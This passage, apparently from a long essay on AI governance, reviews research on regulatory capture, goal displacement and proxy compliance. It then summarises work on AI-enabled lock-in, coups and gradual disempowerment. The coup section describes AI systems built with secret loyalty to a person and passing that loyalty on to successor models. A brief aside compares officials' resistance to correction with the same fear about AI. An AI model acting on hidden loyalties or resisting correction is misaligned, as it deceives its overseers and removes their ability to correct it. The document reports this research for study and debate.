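An official can also serve an industry without being lied to or receiving anything from it. Regulators who try to manage a market in fine detail need detailed knowledge, and Bagg points out that often only the firms have it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner named a related problem "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). US regulators must consider public comments on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they ignore a serious one. This gives firms a reason to submit as much technical material as they can. Public interest groups can't afford to keep up and drop out, so the regulator ends up discussing the details only with the firms.

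In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson expects AI regulators to have this problem badly. They have trouble hiring people with up-to-date knowledge, and even good engineers in government don't know how companies adjust their models after release or how customers use them. When officials ask for help, large companies can present their own procedures as "best practices", which competitors with less money or a different design will struggle to follow.

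But a regulator that relies on an industry's information may still be doing the best it can. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to Moss and Carpenter's book on capture, describes the political scientist Nolan McCarty's analysis of complex industries such as finance. McCarty argues that even a regulator devoted to the public may have to make decisions that suit the industry, because it cannot get the knowledge it needs elsewhere. The public may still prefer those decisions to a ban or to no regulation.

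James Kwak's chapter in the same book describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to believe that helping the industry is the best way to serve the public. Kwak traces this to identity, status and relationships. Officials are more open to arguments from people they see as similar to themselves, people they look up to and people they know. This matters most when the evidence supports more than one reasonable view. An official who has read the same research as a developer's staff, admires their work and meets them at conferences may sincerely judge an ambiguous test result acceptable.

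The remedies for collusion would not help here. A $50 million reward for reporting a dangerous result is useless if the official does not think the result is dangerous. Kwak suggests hiring regulators from a wider range of backgrounds and appointing "devil's advocates" to argue against the prevailing view. Outside experts may not help much, because industries can also influence the professions that regulators consult. Luigi Zingales raises this possibility about academic economists in another chapter.

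### What the critics want for AI

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the title indicates, the Trump administration thinks the companies want to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. It might be sincere, since no developer wants to slow down alone. But companies that agree to produce less can also charge more, so even an honest agreement could look much like a cartel. Outsiders could learn more from the agreement's terms than from the companies' stated motives, especially from whether newcomers could catch up and whether anybody independent could check the safety reasons for each delay.

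In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout opposes three things the companies have sought: the exemption, a special regulator for AI, and preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law. She argues that all three would free the companies from laws that already apply to them, and that companies find new regulatory systems far easier to control than old ones. Expert regulators can help, she writes, but state attorneys general and private citizens must also be able to sue, so that "capture at the federal level does not mean wholesale capture".

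The collusion model gives some support to this plan. Suppose five enforcers all learn of the bad test result, and the public promises $10 million to whichever one reports it. To keep all five quiet, the developer has to give each one favours worth $10 million. Those favours cost the developer $20 million per enforcer, or $100 million in total, which is everything it hoped to gain. With a single regulator, the public had to offer $50 million. Teachout also wants stronger laws on whistleblower lawsuits. Laws that give informants a share of the penalty are about the closest existing equivalent to such a reward.

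The calculation assumes that all five enforcers know about the result. Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that dividing oversight among several regulators makes collusion more expensive, but Moss and Carpenter, drawing on McCarty, conclude the opposite for very complex industries. If splitting up a regulator leaves five small offices without enough experts, each may depend more on the industry. A state attorney general with no one who can evaluate a frontier model would be hard to bribe, but would also have no findings to conceal.

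Teachout expects liability to prevent disasters as well as compensate for them, because investors will not fund a product that could ruin them in court. This has worked for ordinary dangers, and Teachout credits lawsuits with making cars safer and forcing drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. It works less well for the disasters that worry supporters of a strong authority. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can lose only $1 trillion, and no one could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Investors also keep funding companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe.

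Other people who distrust the companies still want a new regulator. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create an expert agency because the government now relies on laws written for other industries and purposes. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also thinks that AI needs regulation, but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Like Teachout, all three expect the companies to try to write the rules. They disagree with Teachout mainly about whether old law can deal with a new technology.

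In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf thinks that AI regulators are especially prone to capture because AI changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Metcalf finds the existing safeguards insufficient and is pessimistic about preventing capture.

Dickinson uses Metcalf's reasons to argue for a free-market approach, in which legislators should rarely write special laws for AI and courts should apply the general law of fraud, contracts and injuries. One of Dickinson's examples of industry influence is California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer had paid for a ballot initiative that would have given Californians strong privacy rights. To head it off, legislators rushed through their own law, which drew some of its wording from lobbyists and industry insiders and contained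 vague definitions and convenient exceptions. Large companies could also more easily afford to comply than small ones. But the example fits Peltzman better than Stigler, since the companies softened a law they probably didn't want.

A request for protection from a competitor would be closer to Stigler's theory. Dickinson mentions a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI urged the US government to ban models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that OpenAI called state-controlled. There may be a good security argument for such a ban, but it would also protect OpenAI from competition, as the Civil Aeronautics Board protected the established airlines. An official deciding on the ban would find it hard to separate the security argument from the benefit to OpenAI.

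Dickinson and Teachout have very different politics, but both rely heavily on the courts. The economist Andrei Shleifer, in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, points out that firms are often much richer than the people they harm and can hire better lawyers. Stigler's arithmetic also applies to lawsuits, since nobody will sue a company over $4. People can pool their claims, but like voters, they need somebody to organise them.

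### What a charge of capture has to prove

Carpenter and Moss think that people make the accusation of capture too easily. They define capture as a process in which an industry, by its intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore say what the public interest is, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interests. They should also show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Even Olney's letter falls short of this standard, because it is only one lawyer's prediction of what the commission would do.

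Stigler's own method was looser. He thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. But almost any regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, and later scholars blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the records and found no evidence of improper pressure from the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the refusal.

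Carpenter has shown mathematically that even an honest regulator can favour large, old companies. The regulator has seen more of their products, so it is less uncertain about the next one and can reasonably approve it sooner. A regulator of AI models would probably do the same for a developer whose earlier models it had tested. A newcomer with an equally safe model would wait longer, and might well call the regulator captured.

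A captured regulator may still be worth having. Suppose a regulator prevents $10 billion of harm a year and its rules cost $4 billion, leaving the public $6 billion better off. If industry influence reduces that benefit by $2 billion, the public still gains $4 billion, and Carpenter and Moss call the capture weak. If it reduces the benefit by $7 billion, the public loses $1 billion, and the capture is strong. Only then would the public be better off abolishing or replacing the regulator. In their concluding chapter, Moss and Carpenter say they suspect strong capture is rare, though how often it happens has to be measured.

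These totals could be misleading for AI. If a regulator gave way only on the most dangerous model, as supporters of a strong authority fear, its yearly accounts would show weak capture until the year of the disaster. Requiring proof of intent will also miss some cases, which Carpenter and Moss accept because they think false accusations are the bigger problem at present. Accepting missed cases is sensible when people can repair a regulator after discovering the damage, but less so when they can't.

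Carpenter and Moss's most serious objection to the free-market critics is that industries can also capture the decision not to regulate. They call this "corrosive" capture, and think firms now probably press for less regulation considerably more often than for more. US drug companies fought the 1938 and 1962 laws that raised safety standards, even though the largest companies stood to gain from the resulting barriers to competition. According to Teachout, AI companies have asked for both a federal agency to license large models and a moratorium on enforcing state laws. If their lobbying is a reason to distrust the agency, it is also a reason to distrust the moratorium. A legislature that does nothing about AI may have been persuaded by Dickinson's arguments about the limits of its knowledge, or by the companies' lobbyists.

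### Public power against private power

Bagg's warning about giving the state too little power also applies to the free-market critics. The state never leaves a market alone, because it enforces contracts and property rights and decides who pays for injuries, and small changes in these rules can move large amounts of money. Powerful companies can try to influence those rules too, so Bagg rejects Stigler's conclusion that less regulation is the only cure for capture.

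Bagg compares health care systems to show that a more active state isn't necessarily easier to capture. In the United States, where the government regulates a complicated market of private insurers, people find it hard to tell which failures are the government's fault. The insurers and doctors' organisations that understand the system have many chances to influence it. Where the government provides care directly to everyone, people notice bad service and know whom to blame. Bagg concludes only that people should compare the risk of capture in each case, not that governments should run everything.

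Bagg wants regulators to use simple, public rules, and draws on the political theorist K. Sabeel Rahman's work on finance. Under Rahman's approach, a bank has to show that a new product is worth its risks, rather than regulators having to prove that it is too dangerous. This reduces the bank's advantage from knowing more than the regulators. An AI developer under the same rule would gain nothing by withholding evidence that its model was safe, but would still gain by withholding evidence that it was unsafe. Bagg would also limit the size of companies before they become strong enough to capture anyone, and would fund opposition within the process, for instance by placing official critics inside a regulator or reimbursing outsiders whose challenges succeed.

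Some of these measures have to come early. Breaking up a powerful company requires a government that the company does not already control, and an industry can become powerful faster than legislators can pass a law. Simple rules are harder to write for AI than for banks, because nobody is sure which features of a model make it dangerous. But Bagg's official critics, whose job would be to question results that everyone else finds reassuring, could help with cultural capture, which neither rewards nor strict rules can address.

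Bagg does not want the state to win this contest completely, because companies, unions, churches and universities need money and independence to organise resistance when officials abuse their power. A government that took over every important company to prevent capture would leave its opponents very few means of resisting it.

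## The case that rules and procedures displace their purpose

Even if Bagg's measures work, and no company can bribe, charm or outspend the people who regulate AI models, those regulators could still stop protecting anyone. Over the years they might come to treat the tests in their manual as the whole job, while developers released models with dangers that none of those tests could detect. Sociologists call this goal displacement, which means that following a rule, or keeping an organisation alive, replaces its original purpose. It can happen without a greedy industry or a tyrant, and conscientious officials may be more prone to it than lazy ones.

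### When following the rule becomes the goal

The classic explanation comes from a 1940 essay by the sociologist Robert Merton, reprinted in his *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). Merton argued that a large organisation needs staff who follow its rules reliably, so that similar cases are treated alike whoever handles them. To get such staff, it teaches them to feel that following rules is right in itself, and it instils more of this feeling than the work strictly requires, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Officials then become attached to the rules and lose sight of the aims behind them, until "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". When a case comes up that the rule-makers did not foresee, these officials apply the rules anyway and fail because of the same discipline that makes them efficient in ordinary cases.

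Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted to become a US citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had sailed under the American flag with an American expedition to a base called Little America. They said that counting the base as American soil would mean taking a position on an international question outside their powers. That was a fair concern, but the residence rule presumably exists to show that applicants have tied their lives to the country, and Balchen's time with the expedition was evidence that he had.

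Merton thought that official careers strengthen the attachment to rules. Pensions and promotion by seniority reward people for staying out of trouble. Colleagues who do not compete with each other also defend one another against outsiders. Merton cited reports that officials had withheld information from a new elected superior, or had sent him more documents than he could sign, let alone read. Soares and colleagues feared this kind of resistance to correction from AI systems. Merton thought self-interest explained only part of it in officials, who also take pride in their craft. Even if a legislature removed every financial reason for model testers to defend their tests, pride would still give them one.

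Merton offered examples rather than measurements. For *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), Peter Blau observed officials in a US employment office. Their supervisors had judged them by the number of interviews they held, so they held many interviews and put less effort into finding people jobs. When supervisors began to count job placements, some officials hid vacancies from each other. Blau disagreed with Merton about the cause. He thought that officials cling to rules when they feel insecure, and that those who feel secure adapt more easily. Long tenure would therefore make a regulator's staff more rigid on Merton's account but less rigid on Blau's.

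### When survival becomes the goal

Preserving an organisation can also displace its purpose. The German-born sociologist Robert Michels studied Europe's socialist parties in *Political Parties* (1911) because they were more committed to democracy than almost any other organisations. If a few leaders ruled even there, he reasoned, they would rule anywhere. Thousands of members cannot negotiate or run a campaign together, so they appoint full-time officials. The officials learn skills that the members lack and control the party's money and newspapers, which makes them hard to replace. Michels called this rule by the few, which he expected in every organisation, the iron law of oligarchy. The officials also come to need the party for their living, since a metalworker who has edited a party newspaper for ten years will not want to go back to the factory. By 1911 the German Social Democrats had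 offices, savings and staff that the government could take away, and Michels thought their leaders had become too cautious to risk these for the revolution they still preached.

It has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union in which two parties competed for office and regularly unseated each other. Printers had good wages and high standing, so a defeated leader lost little by going back to printing. Anyone designing a regulator therefore faces a dilemma. Banning officials from taking jobs in the industry makes it harder for developers to buy favours, as Laffont and Tirole's model suggests. But it also leaves officials with fewer places to go if the regulator closes, which gives them more reason to keep it open.

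Leaders may give up part of an organisation's purpose to save the rest. Philip Selznick studied such a bargain in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate cheap electricity and improve farming in a poor region. The TVA had powerful enemies, including private electricity companies. Its directors promised to work through local institutions, and handed much of the farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their advisers, who were close to the main lobby of better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders into its policymaking to avert a threat.

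The bargain gave the TVA allies who defended it in Washington. But the farm programme did little for tenants and black farmers, and the TVA's agricultural staff opposed other federal bodies that were trying to help the rural poor. The TVA also gave up its policy of buying broad strips of land around its reservoirs for public use. This differs from capture by industry because the TVA did not regulate the farm lobby. Its directors made the bargain to protect the electricity programme, which they might also have lost without allies. A new AI regulator with few experts or allies could make a similar bargain by inviting developers and universities to help write its tests. It would gain their cooperation but later find it hard to adopt a test they disliked.

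### Checks that stop the regulator from acting

People who worry about officials usually want checks on them, such as requiring regulators to publish their plans, answer objections and defend their decisions in court. Bagley (2019) argues in *The Procedure Fetish* that in the United States these checks have displaced the purposes they were meant to serve. Bagley, a law professor, blames his own profession, because lawyers tend to respond to a regulator's bad decisions by prescribing more procedure, even if the regulator needs money or better managers instead.

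The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required officials making a rule only to announce it, let the public comment and briefly explain the result. From the late 1960s, judges also required them to disclose their evidence, answer every important comment, and start again if the final rule departed too far from the proposal. Both liberals who feared capture and conservatives who feared regulation supported stricter checks. Presidents and Congress then added reviews of paperwork, costs and effects on small businesses. A significant rule also needs approval from a White House office where, when Bagley wrote, about four dozen people reviewed between 415 and 831 actions a year.

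Each step may look reasonable, but together they can delay or weaken a rule. A rule with a 90 per cent chance of getting through each of six steps on time has only a 53 per cent chance of getting through all six on time. In practice the same few managers handle every step, so work piles up. Opponents can use the delay to lobby or to wait for an election. About one in three court challenges succeeds, which gives officials a reason to weaken a rule before anyone sues.

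A dispute over wetlands shows what this can lead to. The Clean Water Act protects the "waters of the United States", and in 2001 and 2006 the Supreme Court held that two federal regulators had read the phrase too broadly. In April 2014 the regulators proposed a new definition, which covered wetlands within "reasonable proximity" of other protected waters. They reviewed 1,200 scientific studies and received over a million comments. Most commenters on this point found the wording too vague or too broad, and the most common request was for fixed distances. In June 2015 the regulators issued a rule with fixed distances. Several states then sued, arguing that the final rule departed too far from the proposal, though many of them had asked for fixed distances. A federal appeals court blocked the rule nationwide.

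The Trump administration wanted to repeal the rule and suspended it in early 2018. That August, another court struck down the suspension because officials had not sought public comment on it. Earlier court orders still blocked the rule in 24 states, so about half the country followed the 2015 definition and the rest followed older ones. Seventeen years after the Supreme Court's first decision, regulators still had no settled replacement.

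Procedure caused only some of this delay, because a change of president would have endangered the rule anyway. Procedure also obstructed an administration that wanted to weaken protection. Bagley accepts that this happens, but thinks strict procedure favours inaction in the long run. Officials who make a rule have to defend it in court, but those who quietly stop enforcing one usually don't. An AI regulator under the same law could face years of litigation for blocking a dangerous model and none for ignoring it.

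The US workplace safety regulator has also been slow to issue standards, taking more than seven years on average between 1981 and 2010, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The regulator had studied silica dust, which causes lung cancer, since 1974, but had not proposed a new rule by April 2012, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). It issued one in 2016. Experts and officials blamed procedural requirements and strict judges, but also shifting priorities. A GAO director told senators that in some cases the auditors could not tell why a standard had taken so long, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. The regulator was also 50 per cent slower than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so procedures that apply to both cannot fully explain its delays.

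The political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted federal rules over several decades and found that regulators issued many of them quickly. Bagley replies that most of these were routine, and that a regulator may issue several weak rules because its opponents would block a strong one.

Procedures open to everyone also help those who can afford to use them. In one study of 40 rules, businesses sent nine times as many comments as public interest groups. In another, of 90 EPA rules on air pollution, industry sent 81 per cent of the comments and public interest groups 4 per cent. In Bagley's own count of 106 court decisions on federal rules, companies and trade associations had brought 66 of the cases, and public interest groups took part in 30.

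But industry had its largest lead before the formal procedure began. In the air pollution study, before the EPA published its proposals, industry had 170 times as many meetings, letters and calls with the agency as public interest groups did. Bagley argues that strict rules about the formal stage push the real discussion into the informal one. That may be so, but abolishing the formal stage would leave only the informal one, where the public is weakest. Bagley would prefer to redesign the formal stage, and mentions Wendy Wagner's proposals to limit how much material anyone can submit and to subsidise groups that speak for the public.

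Bagley also doubts that procedure makes people accept a regulator's authority. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without asking for public comments or facing much review in court, yet in a 2018 poll 63 per cent of Americans viewed it favourably and 19 per cent unfavourably. Half a century of added procedure has not won over the opponents of federal regulation. The comparison is suggestive, but popularity is different from legitimacy, as Bagley admits. It also cannot show how people would treat an unpopular regulator that nobody could challenge. Bagley wants lawyers to judge each procedure by its effects, and does not propose putting regulators beyond challenge. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, suggests looking to the text of the 1946 Act, which requires much less procedure than judges later did.

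### When limits make an authority stronger

English kings in the early seventeenth century had trouble borrowing money, partly because they could evade most of the checks on them. Mechanick (2026), in *The paradox of power*, retells a famous argument about these kings by the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast. In 1604–05 the Crown made its subjects lend it £111,891 for one year, and it still owed more than £20,000 of this at the end of 1609. Kings also seized goods, sold exemptions from the law and removed judges who ruled against them.

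If a lender expects the king to repay nothing one time in five, he has to charge 25 per cent interest to break even. If the risk falls to one in 50, about 2 per cent is enough. A king who couldn't cheat his lenders could therefore borrow at a much lower rate, but he first had to make his promise to repay believable, which is Kydland and Prescott's problem.

The revolution of 1688 removed James II and put Parliament in control of public finance. Judges gained protection against dismissal by the Crown. Lenders now had some reason to expect repayment. North and Weingast reported that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and this borrowing helped pay for a long war against France. The limits on the Crown lasted because both sides gained from them and later monarchs knew what had happened to James.

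How much the limits explain is disputed. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that interest rates on the government's debt stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution. Lenders may have taken a generation to trust the new arrangement, or they may have been more concerned about wars than about constitutions.

Mechanick gives a recent example from the US office that awards grants to chip manufacturers. Some applicants were uneasy because the contracts left so much to the government's discretion, and they wanted courts to hold it to a stricter standard. Agreeing to this would have helped the office make good agreements, but its lawyers concluded that it had no authority to bind the government in this way. The legal scholar Aaron Nielson has defended slow rulemaking on much the same grounds as Kydland and Prescott, arguing that companies invest more readily in complying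 with a rule that will last. Bagley thinks such cases are rare.

Mechanick agrees that too much procedure can cripple a government, so the two disagree less than their examples suggest. The Crown's lenders wanted it to act, by paying them, and the new limits only made it harder for the Crown to cheat. A company that faces an expensive rule wants the regulator to do nothing, and every extra procedure gives the company another chance to prevent action. Limits are therefore likely to increase an authority's power when people are withholding something it needs, such as money or information, because they fear a particular abuse that the limits would prevent. They are likely to reduce its power when it can already compel people to comply and delay causes the harm.

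An AI regulator would need to analyze both how legal protections for developers could help inspections and how they could hinder them. A developer might show inspectors its trade secrets more readily if courts would punish anyone who leaked them. But a right to contest every test in court before it began would mostly let the developer delay testing.

The number of procedures an authority must follow also does not show how tightly legislators have bound it. Martin and Thomas (2015) argue in *The Treason of Rules* that a new rule can cancel an old one without repealing it. In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt proposed to appoint an extra Supreme Court justice for each one over 70. The larger court would have been a weaker check on him, because he would have chosen the new justices and so needed the agreement of fewer people outside his own camp. A minister could weaken an AI regulator in the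 same way by adding a review panel and choosing its members.

### Passing the test and missing the harm

Regulated companies can also treat a regulator's requirements as the goal, and they may do so out of calculated self-interest. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model how this could happen with AI. In what they call "proxy compliance", a vendor meets the visible requirements but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

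The buyer could be a hospital that wants an AI system for sorting patients. The vendor first chooses how open to make the system to inspection, *t*, and how much to reduce the risk of harm, *e*. The hospital buys the system only if *t* reaches the minimum in its purchasing rules, and then decides how closely to monitor it, *m*. Safety work lowers the probability of harm from *θ* to *θ* − *e*. In the simplest version, the chance that usable evidence turns up is 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*), which rises with both openness and monitoring. The vendor's expected penalty is proportional to the chance of harm times the chance of evidence. Openness, safety work and monitoring all cost money, and each further step costs more than the last.

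The vendor makes the system exactly as open as the rules require, because going further would win no more sales and would make penalties more likely. The hospital gains from monitoring only if it can use what it finds to demand compensation or threaten to leave. Once its staff have built their routines around the system, the threat to leave is weak. In the model, a switching cost *s* divides the share of its losses that the hospital can recover by 1 + *s*. A hospital that would find it hard to leave therefore monitors less. This produces less evidence and gives the vendor less reason to prevent harm, but it doesn't change the vendor's paperwork.

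In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent without safety work, and eliminating it would be best for society. The minimum openness is 0.2. The vendor reduces the chance of harm only to 37 per cent when the switching cost is high, at 9, and to 27 per cent when the switching cost is 1. Adding a strong independent audit, which exposes the vendor to penalties whatever the hospital does, reduces the chance of harm to zero.

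Lock-in makes the problem worse but does not create it. Even if the hospital could leave the vendor at no cost, the same equations would give a 21 per cent chance of harm, because the vendor controls so much of the evidence. The paperwork still helps, since a higher minimum for openness produces more evidence and therefore more safety work. Penalties tied directly to harm would also help, because the vendor could not avoid them by keeping poor records. But real courts usually require proof that a product was defective and caused the damage, and the vendor may hold much of that proof.

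The model uses invented numbers and covers one vendor making one sale, without competitors or reputational effects. It also assumes that everyone knows how risky the system is, whereas a frontier developer often knows more about its model than anyone else. The result about audits follows almost directly from the assumption that the vendor cannot influence them. Real auditors may need the vendor's permission to see anything, and both sides may want the audit to look more rigorous than it is. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that audits can also become proxy compliance.

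The regulator in the model is only a set of fixed numbers, so the model can explain why a vendor aims for the minimum, but not why officials leave the minimum where it is. Merton's theory suggests that they may leave it there because they have come to regard meeting it as success. Stronger penalties would change the vendor's calculation but do little about officials who sincerely believe that the tests are working.

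So far the evidence for the model is indirect. Burnat and Davidson cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that AI companies had only partly kept their voluntary promises to the White House and often reported on them through marketing. This fits the model, but it is a weak test because the model is about penalties and the promises carried none. A better test would compare vendors' own safety results with independent ones, before and after inspectors gained the right to examine systems without permission. If the model is right, the gap between the two sets of results should narrow after the change, and vendors should spend more on preventing harm.

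## The case that an AI authority could become permanent rule

Inspectors who could examine any AI system without permission would be hard to fool but also very powerful. An authority able to stop every dangerous AI project in the world would have to know who owned advanced chips, enter the buildings that housed them, and overcome any government that resisted. Anyone who took control of the authority could turn those powers on political opponents. Bostrom granted that a world authority might become a tyranny with no outside rival to bring it down.

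Tyrannies have been common in history, but none has been permanent. Some researchers think advanced AI could change this by removing most of what has ended past tyrannies.

### Why tyrannies have ended

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes this argument in the most detail. It assumes that developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to set up an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. That would be an extreme case of lock-in, a situation that has become very hard to leave. Finnveden and colleagues go through four things that have brought governments down, to show why those past failures are weak evidence against such a long-lasting institution.

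Foreign powers can end a regime by conquest. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither danger. AGI might help states agree to one, though it would not create one by itself. Rival states could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise and give those systems the weapons to do it. Hobbes thought that a sovereign could not bind itself, but such systems might be able to bind one.

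Rulers also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems need not die, and AGI might speed up medicine enough to stop humans ageing. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would keep power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose it in other ways.

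New technologies have changed which values succeed. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. These changes would stop once people had invented everything important. New inventions might matter much less even before then, because a coalition with an overwhelming lead and any number of loyal AI workers would be hard to overtake, whatever values the next invention favoured.

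The last danger to the regime is rebellion. Many rebellions succeed because the army or the police join in or stand aside, which loyal AI systems would never do. The rest of the population could still rebel, but the regime would have far better weapons and could watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that about $10 an hour could rent roughly the computing power of a human brain in 2022. If AGI had existed then, using it to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost between $300 and $15,000 a year.

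The regime has to deal with all four dangers, because any one of them is enough to end it eventually. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of ending the regime in any year. The regime then has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. If AI removes three of the dangers, that chance rises to 61 per cent, which would be very bad for the people living under the regime. But the chance of lasting 500 years is still below 1 per cent. To rule permanently, the regime would have to nearly eliminate every danger, including any that nobody has listed, and Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete.

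### Keeping the original goals

The goals of a regime that survived all this could still change. Writing only partly preserves a founder's wishes. The Bible still influences people, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they think about a new technology. With AGI, an institution could store a mind that understood its goals and consult it about new cases. This might be a copy of a founder's brain, if such copies become possible, or an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases.

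Digital error correction would protect the stored mind from decay. In its simplest form, the institution keeps several copies and uses the value that most of them share for each digit. Suppose a stored digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in a year, and somebody compares the copies and repairs the damaged ones every year. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about a given digit roughly once in 3,400 years. With eleven, it will be wrong roughly once in two billion years. A mind contains an enormous number of digits, but the number of copies needed grows much more slowly. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies all over the world.

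A system that runs a country has to learn new facts, and these might shift its goals even if error correction keeps every digit intact. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start fresh copies of the original system for important decisions, present the arguments to each copy in a different order, and compare their answers. It could also reset its working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise them. If some line of argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could forbid anyone to pursue it. A sufficiently frightened regime could halt philosophy, or even all technological progress, so that it never had to apply its original goals to a new situation.

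Comparing copies of an AI system works well against random changes, but the copies share the system's flaws and could all go wrong together. Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing information and resisting outside attack are solid. Because of this shared risk, they are less certain that anyone could give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting, though they know of no convincing objection to complete stability. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a stagnant society could achieve it. Alien civilisations aside, they also think a society stable for a trillion years is more likely possible than not.

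These claims are all about what is feasible. Even if hardly anyone would build an institution that they could not change later, a society that has a steady chance each year of entering a state nobody can leave will probably end up there eventually. If that chance is one in a thousand per year, the probability of being in that state is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and 99 per cent after 5,000.

### Ruling without soldiers or officials

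Somebody would first have to gain that much power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group do so, even in an established democracy. At present a dictator needs soldiers to enforce orders, officials to carry them out and workers to fund the government, and any of them may refuse. In an invented example, a plot needs 50 officers, each with a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, so it has an 8 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only three people, that chance rises to 86 per cent.

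The simplest way for a leader to get loyal AI systems is to demand their obedience openly. A head of state might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and engineers rushing to keep up with a rival country might train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. The robots would then carry out illegal orders in some situations. If the leader used them in a coup, machines could later replace even the supporters who helped, leaving the new ruler with nobody to answer to.

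AI systems could also be loyal to someone in secret. The head of a frontier developer might order an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly serve that person. Those systems could do the same to their successors, some of which could end up in the army. This requires AI to do much of the work of building AI, which is already happening. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its codebase in September. This does not show that a secret loyalty would go undetected, because people can still review AI-written code, but they have much more to review.

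Finally, a few people might keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan the coup, design weapons or hack into an army's robots. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI system as capable as a top expert. It stresses that AI would have to become much more capable than it was in 2025, and that loyal robots are dangerous only if governments put them in armies and ministries. It also thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low if people start on them early.

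### Losing influence without a seizure of power

People could lose control even if nobody wanted to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems become better and cheaper than people at almost every job, including making decisions and keeping people company, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

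The English Parliament gained control of the Crown's finances largely because the Crown needed money. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has much less need to bargain with its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to have little incentive to give them representation. If four-fifths of a government's revenue came from people's work, a general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If only one-fifth did and AI companies supplied the rest, the government could wait for the strikers to run out of money. Citizens could still vote, but the government would lose less by ignoring the result.

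Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may struggle to protect their position through the law, even if they notice it weakening, because losses in one area make it harder to resist in the others. Companies that replace their workers with AI grow richer and can spend more on influencing politicians and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. Managers and officials who resist the change lose to competitors who accept it. Even if each step is a sensible response to the one before, the result could be effectively irreversible.

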